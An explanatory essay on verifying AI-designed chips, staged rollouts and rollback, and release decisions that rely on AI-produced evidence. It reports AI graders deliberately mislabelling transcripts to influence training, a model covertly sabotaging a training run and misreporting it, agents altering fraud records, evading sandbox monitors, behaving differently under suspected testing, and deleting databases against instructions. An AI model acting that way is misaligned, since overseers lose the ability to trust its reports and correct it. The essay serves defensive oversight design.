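Engineers repeat the comparison after synthesis and after layout, because software transforms the circuit at each step. Changes in timing make the comparison harder. OpenAI's faster multiplier produces its answer one cycle earlier, so a simple cycle-by-cycle comparison would show a difference. Engineers have to allow for the shift, then check separately that the rest of the chip reads the answer at the new time.

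An equivalence proof doesn't show whether the reference design is correct. If a designer had used the faulty Pentium divider as the reference for a smaller one, the new chip would have repeated the errors caused by the missing table entries and still passed the proof. The proof also covers only permitted inputs, so the list of those inputs needs as much protection as the reference, and the AI should not be able to edit either. Because the proof assumes that every gate works, it can't show how the chip will behave when it overheats or a part wears out.

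### What the other safeguards can and cannot show

If people settle the specification before the AI starts work, checkers can compare the design against a standard the AI did not write. This comparison can't show that the specification itself asks for the wrong thing. The specification may also omit requirements that everyone took for granted, and an AI that is trying to save space has no reason to meet them.

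Verification by a separate team can expose such gaps, particularly if the team uses different tools. Redwood's AI system generated both the circuit and the material for verifying it, so if it misread the specification, the tests could contain the same misreading. A copy of the designing model would be no more independent as a verifier than it is in change review. Design software may make it common for the same AI system to design and verify a chip. Synopsys, a major supplier, has announced a platform with seven specialised agents that work alongside customers' own (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). A company could reasonably use such agents throughout the design and still run the final equivalence check with another supplier's tool. Separate verification is a considerable burden, because verification often takes more than half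 the schedule, according to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*. A separate team also can't test for a problem that none of its members has thought of.

Trial batches test the physical chip's heat and speed and check for manufacturing defects. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, according to Peddie, and OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production nine months later. But trials can miss a rare design fault. Intel estimated that the Pentium gave a wrong answer for about one in nine billion random divisions. A trial of one billion random divisions would have missed the fault about 89% of the time (e^(−1/9)). Repeating the same divisions on more chips would not have helped, because every chip had the same faulty table.

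Firmware is easier to replace than a circuit, and a digital signature helps control who can replace it. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key. The device checks the signature against a public key stored permanently inside it and rejects any file altered since signing. The signature shows who approved the file, but not whether its contents are safe. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds unknowingly signed and distributed updates to which intruders had added a backdoor. An old version's signature also remains valid after engineers find a flaw in that version, so many devices refuse versions below a stored minimum. If an AI helped write the firmware, the people who hold the key should build the file themselves from the reviewed source code, and no agent should be able to use the key. A second team can build the same source on other machines and compare the results. But a fault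 in the device hardware that checks the signature can still defeat these safeguards.

Designers can also include a way to disable a feature later. In 2014 Intel found a fault in a feature of its Haswell processors that helped programs share memory, and switched the feature off with an update. Such an update works only for parts the chip can do without, and only on machines whose owners install it, and it can't reverse any harm the feature has already done. An AI that could change the configuration that disables features might also use it to turn off a protection.

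### Errors, sabotage and deliberate alteration by an AI

A mistake, sabotage by a person and deliberate alteration by an AI could all leave the same fault in a chip, but passing a test is less reassuring when the fault may be deliberate. Mistakes occur without regard to the tests, so if testing catches many of them, engineers can estimate how many remain. That estimate fails if a person or AI that knew the tests designed the fault to pass them. Proofs are less vulnerable because they cover every permitted input, provided that nobody has tampered with the reference or the checker.

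The Pentium fault was an honest mistake, but there is also public evidence of deliberate tampering. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to customers and altering it before delivery. No check on the original design would have caught this, because the equipment was altered later.

The chip announcements described above include no report of an AI deliberately altering a design against its developers' wishes. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies write announcements to publicise their successes, and a case may have been made public elsewhere.

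The concern that an agent would deliberately alter a design is therefore conjecture, based on analogy. People who secure hardware supply chains assume that anyone who can edit a design might misuse that access, and an agent with the same access is in much the same position as a contractor. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent proposed malicious code to a real software project. This makes it more plausible that an agent might try something similar with a chip, but it doesn't show that an agent could get such a change through months of chip verification. A more ordinary danger is that an agent removes something useful from a design because it is scored only on the design's size and speed.

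### A proposal to remove unneeded circuitry

In this invented case, a company asks an agent to shrink an arithmetic unit in a processor that the company plans to sell. The agent finds two parts that appear to do nothing. One is four bits in an intermediate result, which never affect the final answer. The other is a second adder that repeats the first one's work and signals an error if the two disagree. It has never signaled an error in three million simulated additions. Removing the bits would make the unit 2% smaller, and removing the adder a further 7%.

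| Check | Four bits | Second adder |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | No requirement mentions them | No requirement mentions it |
| Equivalence proof | Passes | Passes |
| Why the part exists | Left over from an older number format | Detects faults in the first adder |
| Simulated fault in the first adder | Error signal still comes on | Wrong answer passes with no signal |
| Decision | Remove | Keep |

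The equivalence proof passes for the second adder because it assumes that both adders work. Two working adders always agree, so the error signal is always off, and replacing it with a signal that can't come on makes no logical difference. A second checker from another supplier gives the same result for the same reason. The separate verification team finds the problem only by asking the original designer what the second adder is for and then simulating a broken adder.

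Real chips also contain circuits that may look idle until something goes wrong. Semiconductor Engineering summarises a 2026 paper on Google's TPU supercomputers that discusses built-in self-test and a way for hardware to replay work after a fault. An agent that sees only fault-free simulations has little basis for judging how useful these circuits are.

The team rejects that part of the proposal and asks the specification's owner to add the missing requirement for fault detection. The team has no evidence that the agent meant to weaken the chip, since an instruction to save space could explain the proposal. It still searches the agent's earlier changes in case someone let the agent remove other fault detectors.

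The change to the four bits goes through the remaining checks. Engineers repeat the equivalence proof after layout and confirm that the firmware never reads the bits. People outside the design team build and sign the firmware. An update can't restore the bits, so the named executive who approves the tape-out asks what the company would do if the change was wrong. New firmware could route additions through a slower unit elsewhere on the chip. The executive accepts this answer, and the factory makes a trial batch of 300.

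The error signal comes on during testing in two of the 300 chips. The other 298 give correct answers for the same additions, which suggests manufacturing defects rather than a fault in the design. The company discards the two chips and approves full production of the design with the 2% smaller arithmetic unit.

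## Testing changes in stages and rolling them back

A factory makes every copy of a chip from one final design, but engineers can put new software or a new setting on a few machines, watch what happens and take it back if it goes wrong. Suppose a company's agents issue a million commands an hour, and the company has a new version of the program that carries out those commands and logs them. A staged release might go like this:

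1. Engineers run the new version in a test environment, a copy of the real systems that holds no customer data. Keys and passwords from this environment don't work anywhere else.
2. They write down which health measures they will watch, and what value of each will stop the release.
3. They install the new version on 1% of the machines, which handle 10,000 commands an hour.
4. They wait for a set period, even if everything looks fine.
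5. If no stopping rule has triggered, they widen the release to 10% of the machines, wait again, and then install it on the rest.
6. If a rule triggers at any stage, an automatic system restores the previous version and alerts a person.

The team has to set the rules for stopping a release before it begins, because engineers with a deadline can usually find an innocent explanation for an odd number. A rule that only stops the release if more than one command in 100 fails would not stop a version that runs every command correctly but no longer keeps logs. When a change affects the limits on an AI, some of the measurements should test whether those limits still work. The team could compare the number of commands run with the number logged, or regularly issue a harmless command that the system should refuse.

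When a change makes a limit stricter, the system should not roll it back automatically but should pause the release and call a person. Otherwise, if a team tightens a firewall rule and some of an agent's jobs start to fail, the rising error rate could trigger a rollback that reopens the firewall without anyone deciding to.

### Two outages that began with configuration

Settings and data files can break a system as thoroughly as new code can, yet companies often send them to every machine at once. The security company CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. The sensor receives frequent updates describing new kinds of attack, and CrowdStrike classes these updates as configuration data, not code. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released one such update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update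 sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the underlying fault dated from February, five months earlier, when a new sensor version introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every test rule, and every rule of this type released before July, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. One of the July rules had something other than a wildcard in that field, so the sensor tried to read a value that didn't exist. Because part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

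An automatic validator had approved the new rule because it also assumed that there would be 21 values. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike had otherwise relied on testing from March and on several earlier releases that had gone smoothly. Those releases were evidence only about the rules they contained, none of which used the last field.

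A small first release would probably have revealed the problem within minutes, since computers crashed almost as soon as they applied the new rule. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that kept restarting could not reliably download the replacement, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July.

CrowdStrike now tests every new set of rules, whereas it previously relied on a stress test of each new type. It releases each set to successively larger groups of machines, waits and collects data after each step, and rolls back if it finds a problem. Customers can choose when and where they receive these updates. The company also corrected the mismatch, stopped the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

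Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a change that its engineers released gradually. The company carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attack. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were changing the permissions on a database to gain finer control over access. An automatic query used the database to build a file for recognising bots. Under the new permissions, the query returned duplicate rows, which doubled the file's size. The software that routes traffic could not handle a file that large and crashed. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the first errors.

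The gradual release applied only to the database. Every five minutes the system built a new file and sent it to the entire network, so a mistake in a small part of the database could reach every machine. The staging also made the fault harder to diagnose. The file was bad only when the query ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down as well. A release plan therefore has to include the systems that use the changed system's output.

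Some customers were on an older version of the routing software and saw no error pages. That version gave all their traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. This failure would not have triggered a stopping rule that counted only error pages.

On 5 December, Cloudflare changed another setting worldwide within seconds, which disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Engineers had been hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare admitted that it had not put configuration changes through the kind of checks that new software had to pass before worldwide release. It said that being able to change settings almost instantly was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

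By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone that releases settings gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically. Each team must define in advance what counts as success, how the release will widen and what to do if it fails. On the platform that runs customers' own programs, changes reach free customers first. Cloudflare believes the November mistake would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

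Cloudflare also changed how its machines handle a file they can't read. A machine now keeps using the last good version, and if it has none, Cloudflare lets traffic through where reduced protection is better than an outage. That is sensible for a website, but a firewall that confines an agent should block everything when it can't read its rules, even though the agent's work will stop.

Changes intended to make a system safer also need staged testing. Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, when a change to automate the removal of customers' network addresses went wrong. One goal of the same resilience programme was to replace risky manual steps with automated ones.

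### How long to wait

How long a team should wait depends on how rare a fault it wants to find. If each command has an independent chance p of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n commands is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the new version runs 10,000 commands an hour and breaks one in 10,000 on average. The team then has about a 63% chance of seeing a failure within one hour and over a 99% chance within five.

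| Stage | Chance of seeing a fault in 1 command in 10,000 | In 1 command in a million | Inactive during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of machines for 1 hour | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| 1% of machines for 5 hours | 99.3% | 5% | 0% |
| 10% of machines for 24 hours | Over 99.9% | 91% | 0% |

A small first stage limits the damage from a severe fault, but it is slow to find a rare one. The team needs to run about three million commands to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one command in a million. That would take 300 hours on 1% of the machines and 30 hours on 10%. Widening the rollout in steps lets the team rule out severe faults on a small share of machines before it exposes more of them to look for rare faults.

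A failure is useful only if someone can distinguish it from ordinary failures. If one command in 1,000 fails anyway, the first stage will have about 10 failures an hour. That count will typically vary by about three from hour to hour, so one extra failure an hour is hard to notice. The extra failures would reach twice the normal variation only after 40 hours, when the team would expect 400 ordinary failures and 40 extra ones. Sorting failures by cause is much quicker, because a single failure of a new kind stands out immediately.

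The last column of the table contains only zeros because a fault that stays inactive during the test has a p of zero, even with a thousand times as many commands. The fault in CrowdStrike's sensor stayed inactive until July, and a longer wait could not have revealed it while every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A test with a non-wildcard value in that field could have revealed it, and CrowdStrike now runs such a test for every field. Similarly, a fault in a month-end routine won't appear in a release that runs from the 10th to the 20th. The team can set the clock forward in the test environment, or treat the first use of any unused feature as a separate change with its own staged release.

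### When an AI can recognise a test

The calculation assumes that a fault is as likely to appear during the test as afterwards. This is roughly true of most accidents, because an ordinary bug doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. Staged testing is therefore effective against accidents if the test resembles normal use. It is less effective against a system that can tell a test from real use, because that system may behave well until the test ends.

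Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, as Anthropic's own figures also indicate. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a pre-release check in which a version of the model considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Considering this possibility doesn't mean that the model believed it or acted on it. A release team needs to know how consistently a model behaves whether or not it suspects a test. cheema calls this "evaluation invariance" and notes that Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude.

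A small experiment suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes giving agents a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards, took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When a sentence at the start of the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

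Suppose a model misbehaves in one run in 100 when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only one run in 2,500 on average. They would need about 7,500 runs, instead of 300, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This example is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because no real model is known to be this consistent.

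A model can also make the opposite mistake, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that the real internet was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found similarly unfounded reasoning about the real people in AISI's July incident. In their follow-up experiments, the model frequently attacked even when it would say, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A stopping rule should likewise apply whatever explanation the agent gives.

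The health measures may miss bad behaviour. 凤凰网 describes an AISI experiment in which models tried to get out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 declined to try in 64% of runs, but 45% of the attempts it made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Roughly 16% of all its runs therefore ended with an undetected exit. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

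A staged release has one advantage over a laboratory test because its first stage consists of real work. The team can preserve this advantage by choosing the first machines at random and keeping words like "test" and "trial" out of file names and settings that the model can read. It should also monitor as closely after the full release as before. If monitoring drops once the waiting period ends, the model may be able to tell that the period is over, and the team will be watching less closely when the model has the most access.

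Good behaviour in the first stage is also a poor reason to grant a new model more permissions. The model can take over its predecessor's work on every machine while keeping the same narrow permissions it had on the first 1%. Letting it approve releases would be a separate change with its own review.

### What a rollback needs

Rollback depends on having an intact earlier version, and agents have deleted data that companies needed. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his project's live database. He had declared a freeze on changes and had not approved the deletion. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically. After an incident like this, people should test whether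 they can recover the data rather than rely on the agent's answer.

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the entire live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in nine seconds, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

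TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that founder Jer Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. By his account, Railway allowed a single request to delete a volume and its backups without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data. The access keys also had such broad permissions that an agent working in the test environment could reach live storage. So no step required a person to approve the deletion.

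The incident involved a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS started to rebuild its records by hand, but PC Gamer reports that the incident ended well thanks to Railway's involvement. Much of the public account comes from Crane, who had an interest in how people divided the blame.

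Backups protect against an agent only if no account it can use is able to delete them. A company can keep them under a separate account, preferably with a different provider, and set the storage service to block anyone from changing or deleting a copy for a fixed period, such as 30 days. The backup system should fetch the data itself, so that the live machines don't need a key to the backup storage. A copy on the same volume as the live data is useful for undoing a small mistake, but it is lost if the volume is lost. Locking the copies means that the company pays for storage it can't free up quickly and needs a lawful way to handle requests to erase personal data from them.

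Restoring the old version of a program doesn't restore database records that the new version has altered. Suppose a database records separately whether each account may read, edit or approve documents, and a new version replaces the three answers with a single "has access". After a rollback, the old program needs all three answers, but the database contains only one. If an engineer fills the gap by entering "yes" for all three, everyone who could read a document can now approve it.

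The team can avoid this by adding the new column beside the old ones and having the program fill in both during the waiting period. The team deletes the old columns only later, in a separate change with its own approval. The drawback is some duplicate data and untidy code, which may remain for years if nobody sets a removal date.

A team also has to rehearse recovery and measure how long it takes. Suppose the nightly backup runs at 02:00 and an agent deletes the database at 16:00. The company loses 14 hours of records unless it keeps a separate log of changes. If the database is two terabytes and the backup system can restore 200 megabytes a second, copying alone takes about 2.8 hours. Engineers then have to check the restored data and restart everything that uses it. A manager who knows only that backups exist may expect service to resume within half an hour.

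Working out what to restore can take longer than restoring it. In the November outage, Cloudflare's first automatic test detected a problem at 11:31, but engineers did not focus on returning to an older file until 13:37. That file was in place across the network 53 minutes later. Automatic rollback can remove much of the delay when a fault appears soon after a staged change, because the system already has a record of what changed.

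During both of Cloudflare's outages, its own security systems kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed. Cloudflare reports that it has since created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. A company that uses AI agents should prevent them from using such emergency access.

### What a rollback cannot undo

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, but it doesn't retrieve anything that has already left the system or undo what people have done in response. Teams can reduce these effects only by planning for them before the release.

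| What happened before the rollback | What remains afterwards | What the team can do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaked | The recipient still has it | Keep sensitive data off the first machines |
| Someone copied model weights | The copy still works | Keep the weights out of reach of the system under test |
| The system sent messages | People may have read or forwarded them | Hold outgoing messages for a person to release |
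| The system paid a supplier | The supplier has the money and may have shipped the goods | Set a low daily limit during the first stage |
| People made decisions using faulty results | The decisions still stand | Mark results from a new version as provisional |

Decisions that people made while a faulty version was running are the easiest to overlook in a rollback, because no log of the system's own actions will contain them. For example, a new version of a monitoring tool might miss half of an agent's rule violations for three days. A manager who sees the unusually clean reports might then give the agent permission to approve software releases. Even if engineers roll the tool back within ten minutes of discovering the fault, the agent keeps its new permission, which is in a different system and was properly approved by an authorised person.

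After a rollback, someone should therefore find out who used the faulty version's results and ask them to reconsider their decisions. In the example, the manager should withdraw the permission until the restored tool has checked the three missing days. If the team suspects that an AI or an intruder caused the fault deliberately, it can't assume that the earlier version is clean, and it will need to do more than roll back.

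## Deciding on a release when the AI helped produce the evidence

Before a developer releases a new model, it usually runs thousands of tests, and nobody reads all the output. The people who decide on the release see some scores, a few examples and a summary. AI models now help to produce all of these, so an AI can influence the decision in several ways without taking part in it:

- It writes or repairs the test code, which affects what the tests measure.
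- It grades the results, because there are too many for people to read.
- It summarises the findings, and so chooses which ones a busy executive sees first.
- It advises the people who decide, for example when one of them asks whether a failed test matters.

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the infrastructure that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. It acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurement of its own abilities. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of coherent, dangerous goals. That reason is somewhat circular if any of the tests for such goals ran on infrastructure the model had repaired. Anthropic also warned that hurried teams "may accept code changes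 they don't fully understand", which can happen even with a well-behaved model.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for publishing this but said that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He wanted outside evaluators with real authority.

### Honest error, bias and deliberate distortion

Honest errors occur regardless of what anyone wants the result to be. Biased errors lean towards a preferred result, although nobody has decided to falsify anything. In deliberate distortion, the grader knows the right answer and records a different one. All three can leave an executive with the same wrong number, but a check that finds honest errors may miss deliberate distortion.

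Even published evidence sometimes contains honest errors. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected its system card for Mythos 5, which had described a change to how one test was graded, although the published scores were produced before that change was in place. Nothing suggests that an AI caused the mistake. Automated filters can also discard evidence. Mowshowitz notes that one stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alarms.

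Bias is harder to demonstrate, because each biased judgement can look reasonable on its own. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning for part of its models' behaviour in that summer's cybersecurity incidents. An AI's advice may also make people more confident but not more accurate. WVU's *From the AI Frontier* (2026), a university newsletter, mentions a study in which AI advice reduced people's accuracy from 27% to 9% while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. This is a secondhand report of one study, so it is weak evidence of how executives would respond.

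The best evidence of deliberate distortion comes from staged experiments, although agents at OpenAI have also tampered with real evaluation systems.

### Graders that changed their answers

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would grade differently if it disliked how the grades would be used. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Ten involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, and eight involved surveillance of citizens. Another model judged whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant", even if the refusal was admirable.

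In the main version, the judge's instructions said that developers would use transcripts labelled non-compliant to discourage similar behaviour in future models. An honest label would therefore help to train refusals out of those models. In a second version, the researchers left out the sentence about consequences. In a third, they restored it but let the judge decline to label a transcript. Each judge made 90 judgements per version. The table gives the share of wrong labels.

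| Judge | Honest label discourages refusals | No consequence stated | Consequence stated, but judge may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 26.7% |

The researchers also reversed the consequence, so that training would discourage behaviour labelled "compliant". Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3.3% and Mythos Preview's to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so difficulty in understanding them can't explain the change. In some reasoning summaries, the judge acknowledged that the honest answer was "non-compliant" and then chose the other label because of its effect on training.

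The errors in the second version look more like bias. Where the researchers inspected the reasoning, the judges did not mention how anyone would use the labels. They usually reinterpreted the question, such as by treating a refusal as obedience to some higher rule. When the researchers specified that ethical refusals still counted as non-compliant, Mythos Preview's error rate in the main version fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused to. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time.

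Judges from other developers made fewer errors in the main version, with 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't show that they are safer graders in general, because the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about. Opus 4.8's initial error rate of 50.0% also needed correcting, because a length limit had cut off some of its answers before it reached a label.

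The same thing happened when the grader had first carried out a long audit of another model. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no errors. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 runs had an error. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote an accurate report of the other model's refusal and then labelled it compliant. Someone could have caught this error by reading the report, but not from a count of labels alone.

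### Hidden changes, altered records and a persuaded colleague

Lynch and colleagues staged three other situations relevant to release evidence. In the first, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory objected to an experiment and was overruled. As that agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly altered an input so that the training run had no real effect, and reported a routine success. It admitted this only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved input and whether the summary left out any changes. Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, though many of them intervened openly. Specific questions helped here, but a release team should also check the files against the approved ones, because another agent might lie.

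People can also ask an AI to distort evidence. In a fraud scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.8 in one and Sonnet 4.6 in none. A manager who badly wants a release might similarly get an agent to alter a table of test results.

In the last scenario, which was about a release, Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic. It found an older test suggesting that the company was about to overstate a new model's resistance to attack. It told the company's leaders, who said they had seen the files and were confident in the result. After the launch, the system blocked its attempt to contact outside auditors. Opus 4.5 then gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence, told her which outside channels a person could use, and helped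 her word a post so that it looked like an ordinary technical question. The agent's concern was legitimate in this story, but it still got a person to do what its own permissions prevented. The researchers had no reliable automatic way to count such cases.

These rates come from staged tests with 20 runs per model, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often its own graders distort results, but they are a good reason to check.

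### Claude's review of its developer's risk report

Anthropic asked Claude to review the August 2026 risk report, which assessed Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code. The company asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything, and the review took 24 minutes.

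Claude began by stating its conflict of interest. It called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful. However, it considered one section of the draft "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but said it would have needed more time to address the first two in detail.

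The main argument for such a review is that Claude could search records that an outside reader will never see. Anthropic could also easily repeat it for every draft. The main argument against it is that Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment. This is a specific concern because Claude judges in the mislabelling experiments often changed their labels to protect behaviour they approved of. Claude also couldn't find anything that nobody had recorded.

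These objections apply much more to the model's praise than to its criticisms. Staff can check for themselves whether a data filter failed, but they can't easily check a general statement that a draft is faithful. A developer can therefore use a model's review as a list of leads for people to follow up, but should give little weight to the model's approval.

### A procedure for the decision

A team can reduce its dependence on the AI's honesty with five steps.

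1. Write the release criteria before anyone knows the results.
2. Record which model touched which piece of evidence.
3. Have people, or an unrelated AI system, regrade a sample.
4. Name the person who decides.
5. Release in stages, and keep the ability to withdraw the model.

The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, records that Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in 2024. It now requires an argument that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold. The company explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

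Those problems are real, but a flexible argument leaves more room for bias. Anthropic could easily have ruled out one dangerous level of ability, automating an entry-level researcher's work, if Opus 4.6 had scored below certain thresholds, but the model roughly reached them. The company then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could do that work with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

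Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people who might make them. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may meet the old description but not the new one. Anthropic says the revision better reflects the threat it is worried about. Mowshowitz finds the new wording reasonable as a primary scenario, but thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule while a decision that depends on it is pending. A workable compromise is to allow changes but record the date, the reason and which results people had already seen.

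For the second step, the record can be short. This one is invented.

| Evidence | What an AI did | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Test code | The new model fixed two faults | An engineer reviewed both fixes and reran the tests |
| Grades | Another developer's model graded 1,000 transcripts | People regraded 100 |
| Summary | The new model wrote the first draft | The head of safety compared every figure with the stored results |
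| Advice | The new model told an executive that one failure was harmless | A specialist examined the failure without seeing that advice |

The record shows when several pieces of evidence depend on the same model. Investigators can also use it to identify what to check again if they later find a fault in that model. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, because models might have manipulated key evidence.

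The company's policy clearly assigns the fourth step to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, and they receive internal criticism along with the report. For Opus 4.6, a separate internal team reviewed the findings first. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, usually hear about the decision afterwards. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how little the company's models add to risks that other developers already create.

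At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. This gives people who know the evidence a way to object, though the chief executive still has commercial reasons to release the model.

### Regrading 100 transcripts out of 1,000

In this invented case, a developer wants to know how often a new model breaks a minor rule, such as asking before it deletes a temporary file. The developer decides in advance to release the model only if it can be 95% confident that at most 50 of 1,000 test transcripts contain a violation. Any attempt to switch off monitoring will stop the release, however few minor violations there are.

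An AI grades all 1,000 transcripts and reports 20 violations. People then regrade 100 chosen at random, without seeing the AI's grades. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the people are always right and that every disagreement is a violation the AI missed. If the AI missed D violations in total, the chance that none of them is in the sample is

C(1000 − D, 100) / C(1000, 100)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For D = 28 this is 5.0%, and for larger D it is lower. A sample with no disagreements therefore gives an upper limit of 28 missed violations. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

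| Disagreements in 100 | Best estimate of missed violations in 1,000 | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Upper limit plus the AI's 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28 | 48 |
| 2 | 20 | 59 | 79 |
| 5 | 50 | 99 | 119 |
| 10 | 100 | About 160 | About 180 |

Only a sample with no disagreements meets the developer's condition. With two disagreements, the AI and the people agree 98% of the time, and the best estimate of the total is 40 violations, which is under the limit. But the true total could be as high as 79, so the team hasn't shown whether the model passes or fails.

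More regrading can settle the question. Suppose people regrade another 300 transcripts and find four more missed violations, making six in 400. The upper limit on missed violations falls to about 26, and the total to about 46. At ten minutes each, the extra 300 transcripts take 50 hours. The team should plan for a second round before it starts regrading, with a slightly stricter limit to allow for the extra chance of passing. If it keeps sampling until the number looks good, it introduces another bias.

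A random sample is much worse at finding rare, deliberate distortion. If the new model tried to switch off monitoring in ten of the 1,000 transcripts and the AI grader passed all ten, there is about a 35% chance that the sample contains none of them. People should also read every transcript in which the model touched its monitoring or permissions, and find these with a simple search instead of asking the AI grader. They can add transcripts with known violations to see whether the grader reports them.

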